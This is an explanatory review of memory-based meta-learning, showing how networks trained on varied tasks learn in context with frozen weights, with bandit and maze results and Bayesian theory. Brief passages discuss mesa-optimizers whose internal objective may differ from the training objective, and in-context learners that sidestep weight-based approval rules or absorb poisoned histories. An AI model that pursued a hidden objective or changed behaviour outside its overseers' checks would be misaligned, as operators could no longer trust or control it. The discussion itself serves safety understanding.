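# Learning algorithms that emerge inside networks trained on changing tasks

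## Learning in the weights and learning in the activations

A neural network normally learns only while its developers train it. But some networks trained on many varied tasks keep learning afterward, using their recent inputs to get better at the current task without changing their stored parameters. Such a network is called an in-context learner, and the training that produces it is called memory-based meta-learning.

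In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a network on slot-machine problems with two arms. Each arm paid either 1 or nothing, with a probability that the researchers drew at random between 0 and 1 and hid from the network. After every 100 pulls, they reset the network's memory and gave it a new pair of arms. After 20,000 of these episodes, they set the learning rate to zero, which fixed the network's parameters, and ran 300 new episodes. The network still worked out which arm paid better within each episode. Training took two million pulls, but the trained network needed at most 100 to assess a new pair. Its only inputs were its last choice, the last reward and the number of the current pull. When the researchers removed the reward from the inputs, the network performed no better than chance.

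### Weights, activations and memory

The parameters that stayed fixed are the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training adjusts them a little at a time. Activations are the numbers the units take on as the network processes an input, and they change from input to input even when the network isn't being trained.

For activations to carry learning, some of them have to last. In a recurrent network, the kind that Wang and colleagues used, part of the activations from one step feed back in at the next. Write $h_t$ for this hidden state at step $t$, $a$ for the action, $r$ for the reward and $\theta$ for the weights. Then

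$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}),$$

and the network picks its next action on the basis of $h_t$. After training, $\theta$ is constant and $h$ keeps moving. Whatever the network has picked up about the current pair of arms has to sit in $h$, which in this experiment meant a memory layer of 48 units.

A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, has no such loop. It takes in a stretch of recent input all at once, and the computation at each position can use everything earlier in the stretch. The longest stretch it can take in is its context window. Its record of the current task is the history itself, which it processes again at each decision. Anything that drops out of the window no longer affects the output unless another part of the system stores it and feeds it back in.

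### What counts as learning well

The slot-machine problem is a bandit: a repeated choice among options whose average payoffs the chooser does not know. Every pull both earns something and reveals something, so the chooser has to explore the arms and also exploit the one that looks best. The usual measure of failure is regret, the total reward lost compared with someone who knew the best arm from the start. If $\mu^*$ is the average payoff of the best arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the arm pulled at step $t$, then regret over $T$ pulls is

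$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}).$$

With arms that pay 0.8 and 0.3 on average, ten pulls of the worse arm cost a regret of 5.

No strategy has the lowest regret on every bandit, since one that always pulls the left arm is perfect whenever the left arm is better. A strategy is Bayes-optimal if it achieves the best possible average result, given how likely each bandit is to come up and the observations so far. Suppose every payout rate between 0 and 1 is initially equally likely, and the first arm has produced one win and one loss. Its estimated payout rate is then one half, the same as for the untried second arm. A Bayes-optimal player with many pulls left tries the second arm, because there is more to learn about it and enough time to use that information. As Wang and colleagues note, computing the full strategy exactly is feasible only for a few simple families of bandit.

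A network can perform close to Bayes-optimally without doing Bayesian calculations internally. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on several kinds of bandit and compared them with Thompson sampling, a Bayesian method that draws one plausible set of payout rates from its current beliefs and pulls the arm that would be best under those rates. The transformers could perform much like Thompson sampling, but their choice probabilities shifted systematically when the history of past pulls was shuffled. A Bayesian sampler's probabilities should stay the same, because the order of pulls carries no information in these bandits. For versions that also predicted rewards, choice probabilities changed on average when the model extended the history with its own predictions, which would not happen with a Bayesian sampler. Theorems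 that treat such transformers as Bayesian samplers assume unlimited training data and a sufficiently expressive model, both of which real training runs lack.

### Two loops

Two learning processes run here, one inside the other. The outer process is ordinary training, called outer training from here on. It draws a task from the task distribution (the probabilities with which the various tasks come up), lets the network deal with that task for a while, and adjusts the weights in the direction that raises total reward. The inner process is whatever the network does with its inputs in the meantime. Outer training looks for weights $\theta$ that maximize

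$$\mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t \;\middle|\; M, \theta\right]\right],$$

where $M$ is a task, $p(M)$ is the task distribution, and the sum runs over the whole encounter with that task.

Because that sum counts early pulls as well as late ones, weights that lead the network to explore for a few pulls and then use what it has learned score higher than weights that favour one arm regardless. Training can therefore produce exploration without anyone writing a rule for it. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) describe this in terms of belief. When different tasks call for different strategies, an agent has to act according to which task it is probably facing, and its only evidence is its own history of actions and rewards. They called the outer process "slow" reinforcement learning and the inner one "fast". One task could span several episodes, such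 as repeated visits to the same maze. They kept the hidden state between visits and reset it only when the maze changed, so that the network still had what it learned on the first visit when it began the second.

*Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an outer loop that shapes the weights to implement an inner-loop algorithm. This inner algorithm runs in the network's activations and can have very different properties from the algorithm that trained the network. For example, outer training may need thousands of episodes to change the weights appreciably, while the trained network may change its behaviour after a single reward. So developers cannot work out how a running network learns just from knowing how they trained it.

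Meta-learning, the wider field of learning how to learn, also has a branch in which adaptation to a new task does change the weights. Its standard method is model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, from 2017. Outer training there searches for a good starting set of weights $\phi_0$. On meeting a new task, the system gathers some experience, estimates how the expected reward $J$ would respond to a small change in each weight, and takes a step:

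$$\phi_1 = \phi_0 + \alpha \nabla_{\phi_0} \hat{J}(\phi_0),$$

with $\alpha$ the size of the step. People wrote this inner procedure, and outer training chooses only where it starts. The difference is easy to check from outside. Comparing the weights before and after a MAML system adapts will reveal the adaptation, while an in-context learner's weights are identical at both times.

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) compares the two approaches. MAML has to collect full episodes before it can update, whereas a recurrent learner can respond at every step. But a gradient step is a general-purpose update that can, under some conditions, make progress even on tasks unlike any in training. A procedure learned from a narrow set of tasks may fail on them.

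That argument suggests that recurrent learners should do worse on unfamiliar tasks, but the evidence is mixed. In *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) review results on simulated movement tasks outside the training distribution. On one of these, a running robot with a target speed, MAML, which uses the general-purpose update, scored no better than about −400. The recurrent method of Duan and colleagues scored about −150 and a transformer about −100, where closer to zero is better. On several other benchmarks, though, the same recurrent method improved slightly at first and then hardly at all.

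### From fixed-weight networks to reinforcement learners

The idea is older than deep learning. Cotter and Conwell published "Fixed-weight networks can learn" in 1990, and Wang and colleagues trace their own method to work by Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues in 2001. In a companion paper to that work, *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001) proposed that any recurrent network is already a learning machine, though a very inefficient one when its weights are random, and that gradient training can improve it if the training data mix many different rules. They fed their networks a stream of examples from the sixteen possible logical functions of two inputs, changing the function every 256 steps and supplying at each step the correct answer to the previous one. Of the designs they tried, only the LSTM, a recurrent network with gated memory cells, fully succeeded.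 With its weights fixed, it needed about ten steps to pick up each new function. Its memory cells held a four-digit binary code for the sixteen functions, so in this case learning meant recognizing which known function was in use. A larger LSTM also learned quadratic functions, which vary continuously and cannot be listed this way, from roughly 35 examples each. In 2016 Wang and colleagues at DeepMind, and independently Duan and colleagues at Berkeley and OpenAI, replaced the correct answers with rewards, so the networks had to gather information by acting. Transformers later took over much of the recurrent network's role, and Hoppmann and Scholz describe them as models that learn how to learn "just by emergence", without anyone having designed them for it.

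### Four kinds of shifting task

A claim that these networks cope with changing tasks can refer to any of four quite different situations, and success in one is weak evidence of success in the others.

In the mildest form of change, each episode brings a new task from a fixed distribution. In the opening example, for instance, each pair of arms was new to the network, but the odds of meeting any particular pair never changed, and the test episodes came from the same source as the training ones. Bayes-optimality has an exact meaning here. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, observe that many current evaluations measure only performance on held-out tasks or average improvement with longer inputs, and neither measure shows whether an agent can recover after a change.

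Changes within an episode are harder to handle. The stream of logical functions was non-stationary, meaning that the rule behind the data changed over time, and the network was not told when it reached a switching point. Run and Ding point out that old observations can go stale and mislead, then become useful again if an earlier rule returns. They classify such changes by what changes, how the change unfolds (abruptly, gradually or in recurring phases) and how visible it is to the agent. If outer training included switches at some typical rate, each stream with its switches is in effect one larger task from a fixed distribution, and the network can learn how quickly to discount the past. Training without switches would not have taught it to do this.

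The task distribution can also drift, as when a market starts to behave in ways that were rare or absent in the training data. Beck and colleagues note that the mismatch is worst when the new tasks lie wholly outside the training range. The assumptions that made the network a fast learner can then hurt its performance. Wang and colleagues found that performance on bandits with unrelated payout rates suffered when the network had trained on bandits whose two rates always summed to one. Developers often shift the task distribution deliberately during training. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a transformer-based system that learns new tasks in a simulated 3D world, trained on a curriculum that kept selecting tasks at the edge of its current ability.

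Finally, an opponent may choose the tasks or the data, which can help during training. Hoppmann and Scholz describe methods in which an adversary generates practice tasks. They report that an adversary rewarded for making the agent fail tends to produce tasks that are too hard or even impossible. Rewarding it instead for the gap between the agent's performance and a stronger player's yields the simplest tasks that the agent cannot yet do. In deployment, an opponent is not trying to help the learner improve. It may falsify the rewards that the learner observes, which is called reward poisoning, or plant misleading records in the context, which Run and Ding list among the field's open problems. Good average performance offers little protection, because the opponent can look for cases where the learner does badly.

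### Why a narrow service may contain a learner

Eric Drexler has argued that advanced AI could consist largely of AI services, which are systems built and deployed for one bounded kind of task, such as filtering, ranking or forecasting. Operators naturally treat a service as a fixed function. They test and approve a set of weights, then expect the same input to give the same output next month.

Whether that expectation holds depends on three conditions that Wang and colleagues deliberately combined: training across related tasks, a memory, and inputs that show how earlier choices turned out. A fraud filter that judges each payment in isolation cannot learn after deployment. A filter that also takes in the last few thousand payments, along with which ones proved fraudulent, meets all three conditions if its training data covered many shops and several waves of fraud. In that case, outer training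 may have produced an in-context learner that nobody intended to build.

Two copies of such a filter with identical weights could then treat the same payment differently because their recent histories differ. A test that starts from an empty memory would examine the filter before it had learned anything, and a fraudster who can get false entries into the history could influence what it learns. A rule that forbids retraining without approval would not cover these cases, because the weights don't change. How long the filter retains what it has learned depends on implementation details that may seem minor, such as the length of the context window or how often the operators clear the memory.

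Some safety researchers also worry that the learned procedure might pursue an aim of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimizer for a trained model that itself searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. That objective may differ from the one used in outer training, because outer training selects for good performance and the programmers never specify the internal objective directly. This definition depends on the algorithm inside the network rather than on its behaviour, so researchers who agree that a network learns in context still dispute whether it is a mesa-optimizer.

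## Theory: why varied tasks reward a network that learns as it runs

Outer training scores a network on its predictions or rewards, with no separate score for learning. Under certain conditions, though, only a network that learns as it runs can reach the best score. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the main argument for this, and *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) applies it to streams whose rule changes without notice. The argument is easiest to follow for a network that only predicts.

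### Training on a mixture

A task here is a source of symbols, such as a coin with a particular bias. Each round of outer training draws a task, generates a sequence from it and adjusts the weights to lower the network's log loss on that sequence. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the symbol that came next. The loss is 0.29 bits if that probability was 0.82 and 2.47 bits if it was 0.18.

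Write $\psi(\tau)$ for the probability of drawing task $\tau$, and $\tau(x)$ for the probability that this task generates the sequence $x$. The network sees the sequence but gets no label for the task. Over many rounds, it therefore meets $x$ with probability

$$\xi(x) = \sum_\tau \psi(\tau)\,\tau(x).$$

Statisticians call $\xi$ a Bayesian mixture. Developers don't have to write it down or even be able to compute it, because drawing tasks at random produces data that follow it.

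Now take any predictor $\rho$ and compare its loss with that of a predictor that uses $\xi$ itself. Averaged over the training data, the difference is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \xi}\left[-\log \rho(x) + \log \xi(x)\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi \,\|\, \rho) \geq 0.$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only when $\rho$ and $\xi$ are identical. The mixture is therefore the unique best predictor, and any training that lowers the average loss brings the network closer to the mixture by this measure.

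A mixture's predictions change with the data, unlike those of a fixed average. Suppose training uses two coins, one that lands on "1" with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.1, and picks one of them with equal probability for each sequence. The mixture gives the sequence "11" a probability of ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.41, and gives "10" only 0.09. A single coin with the average bias of 0.5 would give each of them 0.25. The first toss is a "1" half the time, so the probability of a second "1" after a first is 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82.

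The same division works for any history. Writing $x_{<n}$ for everything before step $n$,

$$\xi(x_n \mid x_{<n}) = \sum_\tau w_{n-1}(\tau)\,\tau(x_n \mid x_{<n}), \qquad w_{n-1}(\tau) = \frac{\psi(\tau)\,\tau(x_{<n})}{\xi(x_{<n})}.$$

The second formula is Bayes' rule. The weights $w$ are the posterior probabilities of the tasks given the data so far. The best prediction averages the tasks' predictions using those weights. After one "1", the 0.9 coin has a weight of 0.9, so the predicted probability of another "1" is again 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

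A network can end up following Bayes' rule, even though nothing in the training procedure applies it, because of how the training data are distributed. Of the training sequences that begin with a "1", nine in ten came from the 0.9 coin, and 82% continue with another "1". A network that fits this 82% frequency makes the Bayesian prediction without computing a posterior. Ortega and colleagues describe the samples as already filtered according to Bayes' rule, which turns a hard inference problem into curve fitting. This is usually called amortized inference, because the network does the heavy computation during training and then produces a near-Bayesian answer in one pass.

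To make these predictions, the network has to store whatever information in the history helps predict the future. For a coin of unknown bias, the numbers of ones and zeros are enough. There are $2^n$ possible histories of $n$ tosses but only $n+1$ possible counts, so a small memory is sufficient. In the worst case, every history leads to different predictions, so the number of histories the network must distinguish grows exponentially with their length. Ortega and colleagues add that training does not force a network to find the most compact summary, and that runs from different random starting weights can produce different internal mechanisms. The derivation determines the best network's predictions but not how it computes them.

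It also limits how much the mixture can lose by not knowing the task. On any sequence, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of its best single task $\tau$ by at most $\log(1/\psi(\tau))$. This bound is one bit for two equally likely coins, however long the stream, and about ten bits for a thousand equally likely tasks.

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, worked out how quickly the loss falls when each sequence comes from one of many coins. As the number of coins grows, the average excess loss on the next toss after $\ell$ tosses approaches about $0.72/\ell$ bits, so doubling the length of the history halves it. Transformers they trained on such data followed the predicted curves. The calculation also shows that the learner that is best on average can do badly for a while on a particular task. Given a fair coin from a bag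 of mostly biased ones, the optimal learner starts with the right prediction of 0.5, but the first toss moves its prediction away from that value, so its loss rises before it falls.

### Why the network needs memory

Genewein and colleagues call a model memoryless if the probability it gives to each symbol depends only on the symbol's position in the sequence, not on earlier symbols. They also proved that no memoryless model can approach the mixture's predictions on every task if the possible tasks include two whose average predictions never converge to each other, as with two coins of different bias.

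The proof is by contradiction. An earlier theorem shows that the mixture converges to the truth on any task it contains, so its predicted probability of a "1" tends to 0.9 on data from the 0.9 coin and to 0.1 on data from the 0.1 coin. A memoryless model makes the same prediction for both coins at each step, and that prediction cannot approach both 0.9 and 0.1.

Adding layers or units does not help, since the proof makes no assumption about capacity. The same reasoning rules out an exact match by any model that looks back a fixed number of steps, such as a transformer that slides a limited context window along a longer stream. Genewein and colleagues still expect models that look back further to come much closer in practice.

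Even with two coins, a predictor without memory does much worse than the mixture. The best memoryless predictor assigns a probability of 0.5 every time and loses one bit per toss, or 100 bits over 100 tosses. The mixture loses at most about 48 bits on average, of which 47 come from the unavoidable randomness of the coin and at most one comes from not knowing at the start which coin it is.

### How training sets the rate of forgetting

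If a stream switches from one of the two coins to the other partway through, a learner that assumes a fixed coin adjusts slowly. After ten ones in a row, its odds are $9^{10}$ to 1 in favour of the 0.9 coin. Each zero divides the odds by nine, so it takes ten zeros to bring them back to even.

Suppose instead that, before each toss, there is a 0.1 chance that someone swaps the coin for the other one. A task is now a whole stream, including its switching points, and the same derivation holds. The best predictor is still the mixture over all such streams, but it now gives old evidence less weight. After ten ones and a single zero, it assigns a probability of only 0.47 that the current coin is the 0.9 coin.

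| Probability of a "1" on the next toss | After one "1" | After ten ones | After ten ones and one zero | After ten ones and ten zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner that assumes a fixed coin | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Learner that assumes a 0.1 chance of a switch at each step | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, derived the exact rule for this situation, in work on how people judge noisy signals. Let $L_n$ be the logarithm of the odds between the two sources after step $n$, $H$ the chance of a switch at each step, and $\mathrm{LLR}_n$ the evidence from the new observation alone, also in log odds. Then

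$$L_n = \log\frac{(1-H)\,e^{L_{n-1}} + H}{H\,e^{L_{n-1}} + (1-H)} + \mathrm{LLR}_n.$$

With $H = 0$, the first term is $L_{n-1}$, and evidence accumulates without limit. With $H = 0.5$, that term is zero, so past evidence has no effect. For values in between, the term can never exceed $\log[(1-H)/H]$, however long the evidence agrees. For $H = 0.1$ that ceiling is $\log 9$, the weight of one toss of these coins, so a single contrary toss cancels nearly all the accumulated evidence.

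Each learner in the table is Bayes-optimal for its own training distribution but predicts less well on the other's. On a stream that never switches, the second learner's prediction stays below about 0.81 when it should be 0.90. The first learner, which assumes a fixed coin, is slow to recover after a switch, and the delay grows with the length of the earlier stretch. After a hundred tosses of the 0.9 coin, it needs roughly a hundred tosses of the new coin to get back to even odds.

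A network trained to the optimum on either kind of stream would acquire the matching rate of forgetting. Developers would not have set this rate and could not look it up in the code, because it would follow from how often the rule changed in the training data. Genewein and colleagues tested networks on streams with several kinds of unannounced switches, and the networks came close to the exact Bayesian algorithms.

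### When the network chooses actions

A network that acts faces the same uncertainty, but its choices affect what it finds out. If an agent can see everything relevant about its situation, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current situation. Beck and colleagues explain that this fails when an agent must handle many tasks, because the identity of the task, meaning its rewards and the effects of each action, is part of the situation and the agent can't see it. The problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the best policy generally depends on the history of observations, actions and rewards.

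*Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) shows that an optimal agent doesn't need its full history, only its current state and its posterior over tasks. Treating the posterior as part of the state makes the problem fully observable again. Actions that sharpen the posterior then have value beyond their immediate reward, which is why outer training can reward exploration.

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent must name the item of clothing in a picture. A correct guess ends the episode, and a wrong guess loses a point and leads to another try at the same picture. Suppose the agent sees a new picture and thinks there is an 80% chance it shows a shirt and a 20% chance it shows a coat. The best policy with memory guesses "shirt" and, if that is wrong, "coat", so it makes 0.2 wrong guesses on average. A policy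 without memory that always picks the more likely label will repeat "shirt" forever on the one picture in five that shows a coat. The best policy without memory guesses at random, in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, which here means guessing "shirt" two times in three. It makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average, four times as many as the best policy with memory.

Ghosh and colleagues also proved that the best policy under uncertainty may take actions that are not the best choice in any of the possible tasks. They give the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. If it doesn't know which enclosure they are in, it may do better to look through the windows first, even though it would walk straight to the otters in any zoo whose layout it knew.

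The theoretical guarantees for training are weaker when the network must choose actions. Ortega and colleagues describe two training recipes. The first requires an expert policy for each practice task. The network learns to predict the expert's next action, and the mixture derivation carries over almost directly. The result is Thompson sampling, which explores sensibly but does not in general collect the highest possible reward. The second recipe trains on rewards and aims for the Bayes-optimal policy. The data then depend on the network's current behavior, so a network that settles early on one arm gathers little evidence about the others. To avoid this, the recipe starts with random choices and slowly reduces the randomness. They call learning a Bayes-optimal policy far more challenging than learning Thompson sampling.

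### Many tasks inside one stream

In all of this work, somebody draws tasks and resets the network's memory between them. Ortega and colleagues claim that neither step is strictly necessary, and that a network of limited capacity could also become an in-context learner by training continuously on a single stream from a single source.

In their argument, the source and the network's memory each have a finite number of possible states, so on an endless stream the network must return to at least one memory state infinitely often. If the stream is cut at each return, every piece begins with the same memory state, as if someone had reset the network, but the source may be in a different state each time. The source's state acts as the hidden task because the network cannot see it but it affects everything that follows. Training on a long enough stretch of the stream then amounts to training on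 many tasks. For example, a forecaster trained on one shop's sales might in effect be training on quiet weeks, promotions and shortages, and learning to tell them apart. Ortega and colleagues warn that developers cannot easily control what such a network learns to do, and they describe possible undesirable results as an open problem in AI safety.

This claim rests on reasoning and a worked example of how to cut up a stream, not on an experiment, and the reasoning has gaps. The pieces are not independent draws, because each starting state of the source follows from the one before. Continuous training also keeps changing how the network updates its memory, so the same memory state may have different effects early and late in training.

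Riechers and colleagues trained transformers, each on a single source, and found that the benefit of context depended on how much the source's past reveals about its future. For a biased coin whose bias never changes, context did not help, because the trained weights already held the bias. For a source that never produces two ones in a row, only the last symbol helped. But for a source that always puts an even number of ones between two zeros, longer histories kept improving predictions, although the source has just two hidden states.

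Riechers and colleagues count any fall in loss with longer context as in-context learning. Many people would say that a network following the even-ones source is only tracking a state, not learning. The same mathematics describes both, since a task is in effect a long-lasting hidden state. The claim about single streams is therefore most plausible, and most important for safety, when the source's conditions persist for long periods and then change.

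### Where the argument stops

Genewein and colleagues state two conditions for a trained network to behave Bayes-optimally: some setting of its weights must reproduce the mixture's predictions (realizability), and training must find that setting (convergence). Ortega and colleagues admit that optimality is a very strong assumption. Networks often come close on small problems. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues found networks almost indistinguishable from exact Bayesian solutions on short prediction and bandit tasks. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) measured the gap between transformers and the exact Bayesian predictor. The gap generally shrank as the number of training sequences rose from 500 to 2,000 and their length from 5 to 15 examples.

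A network can have a very small average gap and still make large errors on rare histories. For example, the learner that assumes a fixed coin needs ten zeros to undo ten ones. Under its training distribution, a sequence of exactly ten ones followed by ten zeros comes up about once in 29 billion draws. A network in training would almost certainly never see it, and a wrong answer there would add practically nothing to its average loss. The ten-zero figure describes the ideal predictor. A real network's behavior depends on how it generalizes, as Ortega and colleagues say of all inputs and memory states that training never covered. A sudden change or a hostile user would produce such histories.

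Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, list limited data, limited expressive power, imperfect optimization and unfamiliar inputs as the main reasons why large models may depart from the Bayesian ideal. They expect models to approach this ideal as they improve. That is reasonable for kinds of sequence that are common in the training data, but a lower average loss is weak evidence that a model has come closer to the ideal on kinds that are rare or absent.

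The derivation also assumes a fixed task distribution, so it does not cover one that changes after training. A task with zero probability in $\psi$ has zero weight in the posterior, and no amount of data can raise it. If the two-coin learner sees tosses of a fair coin, its prediction never settles on 0.5. Its odds follow a random walk, and most of the time it gives one coin or the other nearly all the weight. In the long run it loses about 1.74 bits per toss, more than the 1 bit it would lose by ignoring the data and always predicting 0.5.

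Changing a network's inputs cannot always repair such a mismatch. In a 2025 paper, Genewein and colleagues took small recurrent networks and transformers trained on coins of every possible bias, and searched for an opening sequence that would prepare each network for a world with just two coins, of bias 0.2 and 0.8. No sequence of tosses can prepare an ideal Bayesian predictor with this training, because more tosses concentrate its posterior around a single bias, while the two-coin world requires two separate peaks. Optimizing the opening as arbitrary numerical vectors instead of real tosses improved the networks' predictions but did not make them optimal, whereas changing the weights could.

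The exact mixture offers some protection against an opponent, because the limit on its extra loss holds for every sequence, including one the opponent designed. But that extra loss is measured against the predictor for the best single task in the mixture, and the predictors for all the tasks may do badly on a hostile sequence. The limit also applies to the exact mixture, and Genewein and colleagues say they can offer no such guarantee for a trained network. Ortega and colleagues point out that training on average loss ignores how the losses are spread, so it produces strategies that ignore risk and break easily when the assumptions behind them are wrong. They suggest shifting the training distribution toward tasks on which the network does badly, which would change the objective and therefore the learner.

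Finally, variety in training does not guarantee a general learner. If training uses only two coins, the optimal predictor only needs to identify the coin and recall its bias, so a memorizing solution is Bayes-optimal. If training covers every bias equally, the optimal predictor after $n$ tosses predicts a "1" with probability (number of ones + 1) / ($n$ + 2), a rule that works for any coin. The derivation predicts the optimum for the tasks used in outer training, not for the wider class the developers had in mind. For coins, this difference soon disappears as training includes more biases, because a thousand biases cover the range densely. But a thousand mazes are a tiny part of all possible mazes, so experiments have to establish whether a network trained on them learns to explore new mazes or to recognize the ones it has seen.

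An example from Ghosh and colleagues shows how the best strategy in training can differ from the best strategy on a new task. A robot zookeeper has to find the otters in different zoos, each of which displays a hand-drawn map that identifies their enclosure. In any zoo, the robot can also find them 95% of the time by looking through the windows. With a limited number of training zoos, it can learn to read all their maps perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo, looking through the windows works better if the robot would misread more than 5% of maps, which can't be determined from its training score.

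## Agents that learn new tasks with frozen weights

Duan and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 1,000 randomly generated mazes, with two visits to each, and it learned to explore new mazes of the same kind. The network received only images from inside the maze and a reward for reaching a target, which stayed in the same place on both visits. In 1,000 new mazes, successful first visits took 52 steps on average and second visits 39. In mazes larger than any in training, the average fell from 180 steps to 152. The network did not get any faster on third, fourth and fifth visits, which training had never included, and needed 43 or 44 steps in the small mazes. It sometimes failed to retain the target's location and searched again. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly with the random starting weights.

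In most experiments on in-context learners, researchers freeze the weights, give the agent a new task that does not change, and check whether it does better late in the task than early in it. Any steady improvement has to come from what the agent retains about the task.

### Bandits and the standard algorithms

Bandits allow a stricter test than mazes because people have designed good strategies for them. Wang and colleagues compared their network with Thompson sampling, UCB (upper confidence bound) and the Gittins index. UCB pulls the arm whose payout rate could plausibly be the highest, which favors arms with few pulls so far. The Gittins index gives each arm a score that includes the value of the information further pulls would give. Pulling the arm with the highest score is optimal if play goes on forever and each reward counts for slightly less than the one before. Over 100 pulls, the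 network had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling but higher regret than the Gittins index.

That result describes only the best runs. Wang and colleagues trained networks with 100 random combinations of learning rate and the weight given to later rewards. They used half of the 300 test episodes to pick the best five combinations and reported the average of those five on the other half. Using separate episodes for picking and scoring limits how much luck can inflate the average, but the average leaves out the other 95 combinations.

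Duan and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with 5 to 50 arms and 10 to 500 pulls. They used a recurrent network of 256 units and measured total reward, averaged over 1,000 new bandits. Some of their results:

| Arms and pulls | Random choice | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 50 arms, 10 pulls | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
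| 50 arms, 100 pulls | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 5 arms, 500 pulls | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network did best when time was short. The standard algorithms are mostly designed for low regret in the long run, while the network was trained for exactly the number of pulls it would get. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it fell well behind the Gittins strategy. It also did better with less time on random decision problems with ten states and five actions. It beat every algorithm in the comparison when it had 10 episodes per problem (156 points against 150 for the next best), but lost to several of them with 100.

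To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to copy the choices of the Gittins strategy, and it then did as well as that strategy. So a network of this size could implement the better algorithm, but reward-driven training had failed to find it, which in the terms of the theory is a problem of convergence rather than realizability.

### Strategies fitted to the training tasks

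General-purpose algorithms cannot use a pattern unless someone builds it in. To test whether a network would learn to use one, Wang and colleagues trained agents on two-armed bandits whose payout rates always summed to one, so a win on one arm was also evidence against the other. The rates were 0.1 and 0.9 in an easy version, 0.25 and 0.75 in a medium one, 0.4 and 0.6 in a hard one, and any two values that summed to one in a fourth. On these bandits, the agents generally did about as well as the Gittins strategy and better than agents trained on arms with unrelated rates.

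One simple rule is optimal for all four versions. The agent gives the left arm a point for each win on the left or loss on the right, gives the right arm a point for each win on the right or loss on the left, and pulls whichever arm has more points. Every pull tests the same unknown number, so both arms are equally informative and the agent doesn't need to explore. An agent that had learned this rule would transfer perfectly from any version to any other.

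Agents trained on the easy and medium versions came close to that. They did well when the rates could take any values, and on the hard version they matched or slightly beat agents that had trained on it. But agents trained on the hard version did relatively poorly on the other three. The best strategy is the same in every version, so it cannot explain the difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the hard version's difficulty may explain it. With rates of 0.4 and 0.6, each reward carries little information, so training may have produced a cruder strategy than the counting rule.

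The rule also explains why training on linked arms hurt performance on unrelated ones. Suppose two unrelated arms give rewards with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9. An agent that follows the rule and starts with the worse arm will usually win. It will take each win as evidence that the other arm is worse, so it may never try that arm.

In all the linked bandits, the agent could pull the arm that looked best. Wang and colleagues also built a bandit in which getting information meant giving up immediate reward. It had eleven arms and allowed five pulls. One of the first ten arms paid 5, and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh arm paid at most 1, but its payout identified the best arm. A payout of 0.2, for example, meant the second arm was best. On the first pull, the eleventh arm paid 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for a random choice among the other ten. Over all five pulls, however, an agent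 that starts with the eleventh arm and then pulls the arm it identifies collects 20.55 on average, while one that searches the other ten collects only 11.

The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and then the best arm four times. Thompson sampling only pulls arms that might be the best one. The eleventh never is, so even with the correct prior, Thompson sampling searched among the first ten.

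Networks can also pick up more abstract patterns. In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow reported an experiment in which monkeys chose between two objects, one of which always hid food, and then moved on to a new pair. Experienced monkeys guessed once and then chose correctly every time. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the task on a simulated screen. The network received raw pixels and had to turn its view toward one of two photographs, which changed sides at random. Throughout an episode, choosing one photograph earned a point and choosing the other lost a point. After full training, a successful network tested on photographs it had never seen chose correctly from the second round on, whichever photograph it had picked first.

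Even with the best settings, only 43% of random starts reached the highest possible score for networks with two stacked LSTM layers, and 26% for those with one. A developer who trained a single network could therefore easily have concluded that the method does not produce this kind of learning.

### Inferring the algorithm from behavior

*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that agents with frozen parameters improve on new tasks as their context grows. According to the paper, the only plausible explanation seems to be some reinforcement learning process in the network's forward pass, the computation that turns an input into an output. That is a fair inference if "reinforcement learning" is defined broadly enough. Wang and colleagues' network performed at chance without the reward input, so it clearly used rewards. But such a broad definition would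 also include the point-counting rule above and recognizing which of a few known tasks is in use, as Younger and colleagues' network did with its sixteen logical functions.

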